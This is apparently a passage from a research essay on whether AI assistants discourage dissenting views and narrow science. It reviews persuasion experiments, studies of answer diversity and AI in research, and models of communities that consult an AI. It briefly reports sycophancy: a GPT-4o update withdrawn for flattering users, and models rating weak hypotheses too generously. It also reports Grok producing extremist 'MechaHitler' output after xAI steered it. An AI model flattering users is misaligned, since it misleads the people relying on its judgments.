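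Some participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but they made up only 1.2% of the sample, about two dozen people, so the margin of error was very large. Historians and the US government accept that MK Ultra existed, so the result suggests that it is hard to talk people out of a truth already on record, which is a different case from a truth that experts still reject.

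Boissin and colleagues studied beliefs closer to ordinary dissent. Participants who did not name a conspiracy theory described another belief that most experts would reject, and their confidence in it fell by about 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. The two groups contained different people, so the type of belief may not explain the whole gap. The study used GPT-4o to identify beliefs that conflicted with expert consensus and lacked support, so it may have excluded well-founded minority views.

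*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) covers the most contested beliefs in these experiments. The researchers asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic opinion that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial, that trade deficits make a country poorer, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the rejected opinion fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About 34% gave up the opinion completely or switched to the economists' side.

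Everyone in this experiment discussed their opinion with ChatGPT, so some of the fall may have come from answering the question twice. But the control groups in the 2024 experiments changed very little, which suggests that persuasion caused most of the fall. Economists are probably right about most of these questions, but the disagreement is partly about values. Someone may favor rent control because it protects current tenants, even after learning that it can reduce the supply of housing.

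DiGiuseppe and Robison also warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants who received it wrote more and argued back more. The experiment used opinions that economists consider wrong, so it doesn't show whether such warnings protect dissenters from mistaken corrections. They might, but they also give people a reason to resist good arguments.

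AI can move people away from the truth when it is mistaken. Researchers showed 2,159 Americans ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 real political headlines, and people became less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves. In both cases, a competent expert could have corrected the AI's error.

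No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can argue people out of a belief that experts rejected at the time but later accepted. There is little reason to think such arguments would fail. In March 2020, a chatbot could have cited the WHO and the Chinese case data the WHO relied on, and a layperson would have had trouble answering.

An accuracy rule would not have solved the problem. Costello and colleagues checked claims with a model that searches the web, so their measure of truth depends on what reliable sources have published. When the WHO denied airborne transmission, the same method might well have marked the correct claim as an error. GPT-5.2's refusal to argue for conspiracy theories has the same limit, because a model can favor true claims only as far as its sources allow it to identify them.

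An experimenter could create the missing case with the marble game. The bag would hold mostly blue marbles, but most earlier players would have said "red." Each participant would draw marbles in private, and an AI would accurately report what most earlier players had said. The experimenter could then count how many participants still reported the blue marbles they had drawn.

### Lower confidence and abandoned work

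All the main results concern what people believe. A fall in belief from 80 to 63 might not affect someone running an experiment, since it can be reasonable to pursue a theory that is probably false, or it might make her stop. None of these studies followed people who were working on the belief in question, so they cannot show which is more common.

The experiments provide some evidence about what people say and whom they listen to. In the second 2024 experiment, people who had discussed their theory with the model became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but it was already low.

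In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posting, although three of the four models had raised belief by at least 16 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

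On average, debunking made people less willing to share a theory even when it did not lower their belief in it. For a false rumor, this is a second benefit of correction. But in the earlier example of ten people with separate observations, correction was harmful because it made people keep quiet. The participants were writing about theories such as a faked moon landing, and few had observations of their own. A nurse who has noticed an odd pattern of infections on her ward might be more persistent, or she might decide it isn't worth mentioning.

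A direct test would have to start with people about to act on a minority view, such as graduate students choosing a thesis topic or doctors deciding whether to write up a strange case. Before acting, they would all discuss their idea with an AI assistant. It would tell one group that the idea was probably wrong, and tell the other group the same thing but also suggest a way to test it. After a year, the researchers could count how many people in each group had pursued their idea.

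## How uniform deployed AI systems are, and who follows them

The persuasion experiments paired each participant with one assistant, so they cannot show whether assistants push many people in the same direction. That depends on how similar deployed systems' answers are and who acts on those answers.

### Counting the claims in AI answers

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims language models make about the same subject. Their 2026 revision covers 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and several generations of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The 155 topics ranged from democracy and K-pop to historical events and public figures in 12 countries.

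1. Every model answers the same 200 prompts about each topic, such as a request for an essay.
2. Another language model splits the 1.7 million answers into separate claims, about 70 million in all.
3. A program groups claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of one claim count once.
4. A formula from ecology, where it measures the variety of species, turns the groups into an effective number of different claims.

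If *pᵢ* is the share of a model's claims that fall into group *i*, the effective number is

e^(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

A model that produces four claims equally often scores 4, but it scores about 2.6 if it produces one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen, which counts against the common fear that AI answers are becoming more alike. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, about 19% more, and the method understates the difference. Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, although this advantage could disappear if AI systems come to write most of those pages. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

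The comparison with Google describes what a population can find rather than what one person usually reads, since few people read forty pages. Someone who reads only the first search result may learn less than someone who reads one AI answer. The score also counts false claims, so some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes.

### Einstein and Euclid

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* avoids the second problem by counting only valid answers. In the first test, the researchers asked ten models to name or write about a well-known member of one of six professions, such as a physicist or a poet. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, and the researchers compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. The second test called for ten attempts at proving each of nine mathematical statements that have several known proofs.

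The models kept giving Euclid's proof when asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. When asked to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, and chose Einstein most often. Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on such lists, depending on the profession.

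Ten answers to the same prompt contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, but the models could name more people if users kept asking for somebody else. However, 22% of these repeated requests produced no new valid name, and weaker models began to give wrong answers, such as naming Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

These tests did not cover disputed claims, and reading about Einstein does not mislead anyone. But the results suggest that much of the uniformity is in default answers, and that users can get different ones by asking for alternatives. This is more useful to a mathematician who knows that other proofs exist than to a student who has seen only Euclid's and has no particular reason to ask.

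### Which side assistants take

The evidence that assistants side with experts on disputed scientific claims is fairly consistent but often informal. *Consensus machines*, an essay by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink, explains why we would expect this. Initial training makes a model likely to produce common, consistent claims and unlikely to produce new ones. Later training rewards answers people prefer, and web search adds material from whatever sources it retrieves.

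Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X, is a useful test because the company has tried to steer it away from mainstream views. Hausfather still finds its replies on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops surprisingly accurate. He bases this on exchanges he has seen on X, where users often ask Grok to settle an argument and get an answer they did not want.

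*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers more than 1.5 million English-language requests to check posts, which X users sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. X users who consult different assistants therefore do not always get the same correction.

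Much of this disagreement probably comes from the posts themselves, since political posts often mix facts with exaggeration. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok's underlying model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on questions with a clear scientific consensus, where I would expect much closer agreement.

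*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 47,899 later requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true. If the users doubted the posts they asked about, about half of these verdicts told them they were wrong to. Only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. In the marble game, verdicts without evidence kept the group from correcting itself.

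Assistants are less reliable on fresh news because they have little established text to draw on. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and they repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. According to its headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

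xAI's attempts to steer Grok have sometimes gone badly. In 2025 the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather hopes that such embarrassments will deter companies from slanting their models, since few businesses want to buy one that behaves like this. He also considers a worse outcome, in which people choose models that confirm their views. Society would then keep its variety of opinion, but for reasons unrelated to evidence.

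Grok may also be replacing Community Notes, the X program in which volunteer users write corrections with sources and other volunteers rate them. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. The program was already declining, so Grok may not be the main cause.

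### Whose beliefs produce evidence

Most people who ask an assistant about a scientific claim will never test it. Suppose that 100,000 people hold a rejected view and that 50 of them are able to investigate it. If an assistant changes the minds of 30,000 of the others, the research is unaffected. If it instead discourages 30 of the 50, more than half of the research stops, but opinion polls would miss this change while detecting the first.

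The line between the two groups is not always clear. Patients know things about their own illnesses that no assistant can look up. In 2020, patients whose COVID-19 symptoms lasted for months found each other online, named the condition "long COVID" and ran some of the first surveys of it. Doctors told many of them they should have recovered.

Clinicians see what happens to patients after a treatment, and some of them publish what they see. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a letter to *The Lancet* about birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug that doctors believed was safe. Students often choose a topic they will work on for years before they know the field well enough to question a confident answer. Funders decide whether people who hold a minority view can afford to test it.

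No study has counted how often assistants discourage such people. Researchers have instead looked for signs of narrowing in what scientists publish and propose.

### AI use and the range of research

The largest such study is by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model on titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957, or 0.75%. They then used another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of that space batches of AI papers and batches of other papers covered.

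The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues compare this pattern to a star, with many papers citing a popular one and few citations among those papers. Individual scientists still have good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

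These are correlations, and the first may arise because AI methods need data, so scientists use them where data are plentiful. Papers that rely on radio telescopes would also cover less ground than papers that don't, but that wouldn't mean telescopes had narrowed science. The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Science as a whole lost range only if scientists left other topics to write the AI papers, rather than writing them in addition to everything else. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully identify cause and effect.

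Most of their AI papers also used older methods, such as programs that classify images. An astronomer who uses such a program to sort galaxies is not using it to decide which theory to believe.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about assistants and funders in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They estimated from word choice how much of each grant abstract a language model had written, and measured the project's distinctiveness by how far it was from what the same US agency had funded the year before. They compared grants by the same investigator, so lasting differences between people cannot explain the result. Moving from low to high AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at the National Science Foundation and about four at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

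AI's smoothing of prose does not seem to explain why proposals written with its help are less distinctive. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts stayed about as distinctive as before. But investigators may use AI mainly for their safer proposals, which would produce the same pattern. At two large universities, NIH proposals with high AI involvement were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding, so if AI does pull proposals toward familiar work, NIH reviewers have not been penalizing them for it.

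### Evidence against narrowing

To study whole fields, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics did not change after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Computer science became more uniform, but that trend began years earlier and has slowed slightly since 2021.

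Medicine and biology at first seemed to narrow faster after 2022. Much of this was because journals had begun printing the same statements about licensing and authors' contributions in every paper. Once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend looked much more like those in physics and mathematics.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, more than the earlier trend predicted. Papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread over topics. Zheng and colleagues checked this because a community can narrow even as its members broaden. If ten specialists in ten subjects all switch to the same two popular ones, each covers more subjects, but the group covers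 two instead of ten.

Their study also shows that comparing users with nonusers can easily mislead. Scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing worked in more fields than their colleagues, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. The gap widened afterward, which may be partly due to AI, or these scientists may have become more willing to explore new fields for other reasons.

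Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analyzed over a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Their measure combines novelty with citations, so AI's popularity may account for part of the advantage. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI users mostly repeat familiar work.

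Papers that use AI seem to cluster around certain subjects, but there is no good evidence yet that AI has narrowed science as a whole. None of these studies measures dissent, and a field can study many topics while everyone in it accepts the same theory. Ulcer researchers of the 1940s and early 1950s, for example, wrote about surgery, stress and stomach acid, but hardly ever about bacteria.

### Assistants that rarely say no

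In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints, without the preprint authors' answers, and asked for hypotheses. More than 5,000 preprint authors provided usable ratings of the hypotheses. Models that reason before they answer produced hypotheses as varied as the preprint authors' own, while simpler models tended to converge.

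All the models rarely proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors propose this in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those papers, no model did. This matters because correcting a mistaken consensus sometimes requires such a claim, for instance that a widely used treatment does nothing.

The ratings are also weak evidence that people are less willing to work on ideas they think are unlikely. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as strongly on how probable it seemed to them as on how novel it seemed. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. If the link between perceived probability and willingness is causal, an assistant that lowers a researcher's confidence in an idea will often lower her interest in testing it. However, the scientists only stated their intentions, and they knew the ideas came from AI.

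When Bao and colleagues asked models to judge hypotheses, the models rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. So assistants can be too agreeable as well as too orthodox. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Assistants probably side with experts on well-documented questions, such as vaccine safety, and with users on new ideas that textbooks don't cover.

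An agreeable assistant protects dissent less than it might seem to. It leaves people with their unusual beliefs, but it also reassures everyone in the majority and does little for the dissenter's work. Marshall and Warren, for example, needed to know which objections gastroenterologists would raise, and they could not have learned that from praise.

### When AI refutes the experts

AI systems have also overturned expert beliefs themselves, most clearly in mathematics. The student who refuted Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication in 1960 did it by saving a step. In an example from Scientific American, the school method of multiplying 12 by 34 takes four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. The two in the middle matter only through their sum, which a single new multiplication can supply:

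(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 21 − 3 − 8 = 10.

Three multiplications are therefore enough, and for long numbers the savings add up.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers would take about *n* log *n* steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that fast in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and experts widely believed that no method could be faster. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

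In September 2026, an assistant could reasonably have told a student that *n* log *n* was probably the limit. Within weeks, an AI system assigned to the problem found that it was not. A model trained on what experts believe can evidently still refute them if someone has it search for an answer instead of asking for the accepted one.

Mathematicians also do not have to wait for opinion to change, because they can check a proof line by line or have a program such as Lean check it. A valid proof settles the question, however many people believed the opposite. The subtraction above takes seconds to verify. Doctors who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers could not check the claim this way, and the trials that convinced them took years. Any harm from AI correction is therefore a much greater risk when the mistaken consensus is in medicine than when it is in mathematics.

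### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec tells assistants to stick to the facts without trying to persuade. If a user insists that the earth is flat, for example, the assistant should keep its position but make clear that it is fine to disagree. On disputed questions, it should describe the significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support, and it should generally argue for other views if a user asks. These rules are sensible when the reliable sources are right. In March 2020, the most obvious reliable source on COVID-19 was the WHO.

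Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That rule alone would give little space to critics of a mistaken consensus, but the constitution also says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. By that standard, had Claude existed in March 2020, it should have told users that airborne spread of COVID-19 was plausible but unproven, and that the WHO denied it. This requires a model to sometimes weigh evidence better than a health agency does, even though much of the text it learned from repeats the agency's view.

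The two companies also treat influence over many users differently. OpenAI's rules mainly address deliberate misuse, such as large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's constitution also covers honest mistakes. It notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

The constitution suggests, in guidance mainly about harmful requests, that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would work best as a policy. This also suits claims that most experts reject, since a few of the people who send them may have evidence of their own. A reply that explains the evidence and asks what the user has observed would serve both those few and everyone else.

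## Models of a community that consults an AI

It could take decades to observe whether AI assistants lead research communities to give up good theories. Since 2024, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have instead built models of communities that consult an AI or learn from one. A small illustration, not taken from these models, shows how an assistant could do harm without giving anyone false information.

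Zollman's four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D, who think it is better, are testing it. In the original example, two discouraging results ended their work. Suppose instead that all four consult an assistant before any result arrives, and that it moves each of them to the average of their opinions:

(0.33 + 0.49 + 0.51 + 0.66) / 4 = 0.4975.

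Although the assistant described expert opinion accurately, nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it, and no new results can change their minds.

If each consultation moved the researchers only halfway to the average, C would stop only after the third and D only after the seventh, unless encouraging results arrived first. If D had started at 0.68, the average would have been 0.5025 and all four would have tested the treatment. Either way, the community's work now depends on the average, and D's unusual confidence can no longer keep the research going when the average is slightly too low.

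### Advice about methods

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Sina Fazelpour, Joseph O'Brien and Hannah Rubin built the most detailed model of researchers who take an AI's advice. Their 100 agents, each representing a research team, search an NK landscape of 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug might decide which program to screen molecules with, which animal to test them on and how to involve patients. The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions, such as the choice of program. Without help, a team can explore only 5, 10 or 15, depending on the simulation.

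In each round, a team does one of three things.

1. With a probability of 10% or 20%, it looks at its most successful neighbor and considers copying all 20 decisions.
2. Otherwise, it may ask the AI, which recommends the ten relevant decisions of whichever team is currently doing best in the whole community.
3. If it does neither, it tries changing one of the decisions it can explore for itself.

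A team adopts a change only if its results improve, and a failed attempt still uses up the round. Teams that are not copying a neighbor ask the AI between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI.

The measure of variety was the average number of decisions that a pair of teams made differently, summed over the simulation. The AI reduced this total by 25% on average. Whether this reduction worsened results depended on whether teams could settle the AI's ten decisions separately from the other ten. Suppose the leading team tests its molecules on mice, and its screening program works well only for mice. A team that uses rats gains nothing by adopting the program. If the program works equally well for any animal, all teams gain from adopting it.

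When at least 80% of the dependencies were between decisions in the same half of the problem, light or moderate use of the AI improved the community's final results. At 70% or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Some of the harm came from teams converging on the leader's methods. The rest came from teams spending rounds on advice they then rejected as unsuitable, when they could have been exploring.

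During the first tenth of the rounds, communities with the AI were well ahead of those without it, however many decisions their teams could explore alone. By the end, communities whose teams could explore only 5 decisions kept a small advantage, but those whose teams could explore 15 often did worse than they would have without the AI. As in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, copying the best performer brings everyone to the same peak. The more capable teams lose the most because they were the most likely to find a higher peak on their own. A laboratory that judged an AI tool by its first year could therefore see a real benefit and miss a larger loss later.

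Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. A randomized AI recommends the methods of a team drawn at random from the top tenth, so teams don't all follow the same leader. A personalized AI considers everything a team is doing and recommends the single change that would help that team most.

| Type of AI | Separable problem | Entangled problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform advice | Helps, but less with heavy use | Little or no help, and harm with heavy use |
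| Randomized advice | Helps, even with heavy use | Little or no help, and harm with heavy use |
| Personalized advice | Helps, but slightly less than randomized advice when the halves are fully separate | Helps |

Randomizing offers the team with rats several unsuitable programs. Personalizing gives it a program that works for rats, and because teams' needs differ, their methods stay varied. With light use, personalized advice sometimes even increased variety. Personalized advice did less well on fully separable problems, probably because it took each team to the nearest peak and left the other ten decisions unexplored. Teams benefited more from it when they focused their own exploration on decisions outside the AI's reach.

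This result is encouraging, but the personalized AI has unrealistic access to every detail of a team's work and the true effect of every change. A version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse, although real assistants also have to infer much of what a researcher is doing.

The teams have an equally unrealistic advantage. They see at once whether a recommendation would improve their work, so the AI can't lead them to adopt anything worse, and they have no beliefs for it to change. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge this. Bad advice only wastes a round in the model, but they expect it to do real researchers much more harm. The model shows how good advice can narrow research, but it can't show what happens when an assistant convinces a team that a promising method is useless.

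### Averaging opinions

Models of opinion do give people beliefs that an AI can change. Most of them build on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. If *pⱼ*(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion in round *t* and *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight person *i* gives it, then

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*).

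If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the group normally ends up with a single opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of the members' initial opinions, with those of well-connected people usually getting more weight.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI that learns from people's opinions and influences them in return. Its output *a* and people's opinions now change together:

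*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σᵢ *αᵢpᵢ*(*t*)

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢa*(*t*)

The training weight *αᵢ* is person *i*'s share of the AI's training data, and *βᵢ* is how much person *i* relies on the AI. The AI keeps a share *ρ* of its previous output, so it updates more slowly when *ρ* is high.

Suppose four people start with opinions of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each gives all four opinions equal weight. Without an AI, they agree on 0.25 after one round, which is the best use of what they know. Now add an AI that learns only from the first three people, and let everyone rely on it for half of their opinion (*β* = 0.5). The AI's first output is the average of those three opinions, which is 0. In the first round, people have heard only each other, so they are all at 0.25. From then on the AI pulls them down while they pull it up, and they meet at

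0.25 × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *β*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, the group settles on 0.125, so the fourth person's evidence loses half its influence. If *ρ* is 0.9, the group settles on about 0.042, and the evidence loses five-sixths. The slower AI reduces the influence more because it keeps repeating its original output of 0 after everyone has heard the fourth person. An AI that learned equally from all four would have started at 0.25, and the group would have stayed there whatever the AI's speed.

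This may seem to contradict the main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues, which favors slow updating. Their model has a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly to their own group. Without an AI, the majority has more influence than its share of the population justifies. By their formulas, a majority with three-quarters of the people gets about 88% of the influence if people are ten times as likely to be linked to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other.

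An AI could correct this imbalance if its developer chose suitable training weights. But the developer is unlikely to know exactly how segregated the community is or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any weights would improve accuracy across a range of such conditions. They find that a range of weights would if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none would if it updates faster.

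An AI that updates quickly learns from opinions that already overcount the majority and passes them back, which adds to the distortion. One that updates slowly preserves more of what people thought before they influenced each other. As *ρ* approaches 1, the group's final opinion approaches the AI's first weighted average. Slow updating therefore helps if the training weights were good, which was not the case in the four-person example.

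Good training weights are hard to choose. When the majority makes up three-quarters of the community and both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 90% of the training weight always makes the community less accurate. Favoring the minority can also do harm. When people rely on the AI only a little, favoring the minority helps if the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and does harm again if they hardly talk.

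Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. They imagine two topics, each known firsthand to only one group. Each local aggregator learns about one topic from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. With local aggregators, people end up closer to the truth on both topics than they would without an aggregator. A single global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics always does worse than the local aggregators on at least one, because weights that suit one topic don't suit the other.

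That is a good argument for learning about a subject from people who study it. The model specifies which group is informed, but in real disputes people often disagree about that. In March 2020, a local aggregator trained on infection-control clinicians would have reported that COVID-19 was not airborne, while another trained on aerosol scientists would have reported airborne spread as a serious possibility.

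### Counting the same evidence twice

People in the averaging model receive all their evidence at the start. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who keep collecting evidence and shows that the group can still settle on a falsehood. In this model, users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and report their beliefs to an AI, which pools the reports and sends back the result. The users are connected only to the AI, so the network is a star with the AI as its hub. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence again each time they consult it.

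With *N* − 1 users, let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each user and *λ*₂ each user's trust in the AI. One trip through the AI and back multiplies the total weight of a piece of evidence by

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.09, this number is 0.81, so the echo fades. If both are 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after ten trips the echo weighs almost seven times as much as the original evidence. Chance errors in the early measurements then grow faster than new measurements can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if the number is above 1 and certain to find it otherwise.

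The low threshold may be less alarming than it looks for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because such an AI presumably gives very little weight to each person it learns from. Users who knew that the AI had learned from them could also discount its answers.

In this model, an assistant that corrects people may do less harm than one that agrees with them. If the correcting assistant takes its answers from experiments and other sources its users have not influenced, *λ*₁ is close to zero and there is no loop. An assistant that learns to tell people what they already think has a high *λ*₁. Correction is safe here only in that it doesn't amplify users' errors; the model does not include an AI that starts with an error of its own.

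Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarized everyone's views. The agents' opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. But the topics were largely questions of value, and the agents received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

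The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of conversations between OpenAI's models and 167,062 people. On moral, political and religious subjects, the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time in conversations with GPT-4 and more varied in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They don't know what caused the drops, and people may have started using the new versions for different tasks.

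### When models learn from models

AI output can also influence later AI answers through published text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which models look up documents before answering, and their answers narrow over time because some of those documents were written by the models themselves. Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully solve the problem. If someone asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes their own article about them, the filter would miss the article even though the model chose the films.

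Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would resist this decline better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then generated new text. The researchers pooled the new text and divided it again for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

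A single model with all the data was best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. Groups of 16 started badly, because each model had so little data, and then improved. When the models were larger, a single model declined more and having several helped more. Replacing a tenth of the AI-generated text with original text in each round slowed the decline, but having several models still helped.

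These results resemble the trade-off that Fazelpour and colleagues found, in which uniformity helps at first but does more harm later. But the models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller than current assistants, they trained almost entirely on each other's output, and no people took part. Predicting Wikipedia's text well also doesn't show that a model can discover errors in it.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends using varied AI agents for research and distinguishes three sources of variety: randomness in the answers, prompts that give agents different perspectives, and different underlying models. Prompts are the easiest way to try to make agents reason differently, but they may change only what the agents write. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced dissent into groups of AI agents.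 With one of Google's models, temporary dissent helped only when the agents went on to revise their views as well as their wording. The paper also cites studies that found that agents with assigned personas often drift back to the underlying model's position after talking to each other.

### Less reason to learn

People may also contribute less of their own knowledge when AI makes learning cheaper. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members can investigate the world by traditional methods or use a cheaper AI-assisted process that mostly returns knowledge near the center of what is already known. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent contributions. When AI content was 20% cheaper, this picture ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount, because unusual knowledge had dropped out. This loss is not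 inevitable, since people will pay for unusual knowledge if they think it is valuable. The model doesn't include an assistant that calls such knowledge mistaken, which would presumably make people less willing to pay for it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) shows how knowledge could decline even if an AI gave everyone excellent advice. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis learns something about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. She does the work for the patient's sake, and the addition to general knowledge is a by-product that mainly benefits others. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, her patient may be better off, but she no longer makes that addition to general knowledge.

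In a simplified version of their equations, let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, *E* what the current generation's effort adds to it, and *d* the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Then

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*Xₜ* + *E*) + *d*.

When general knowledge *X* is small, keeping it constant requires effort *E* of about *dX*². Whether people make that much effort depends on how strongly they respond to rewards, measured by *ε*, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. General knowledge makes learning about one's own case more useful, so people have less reason to learn when there is less of it. For small *X*, the effort they choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power *ε*/2.

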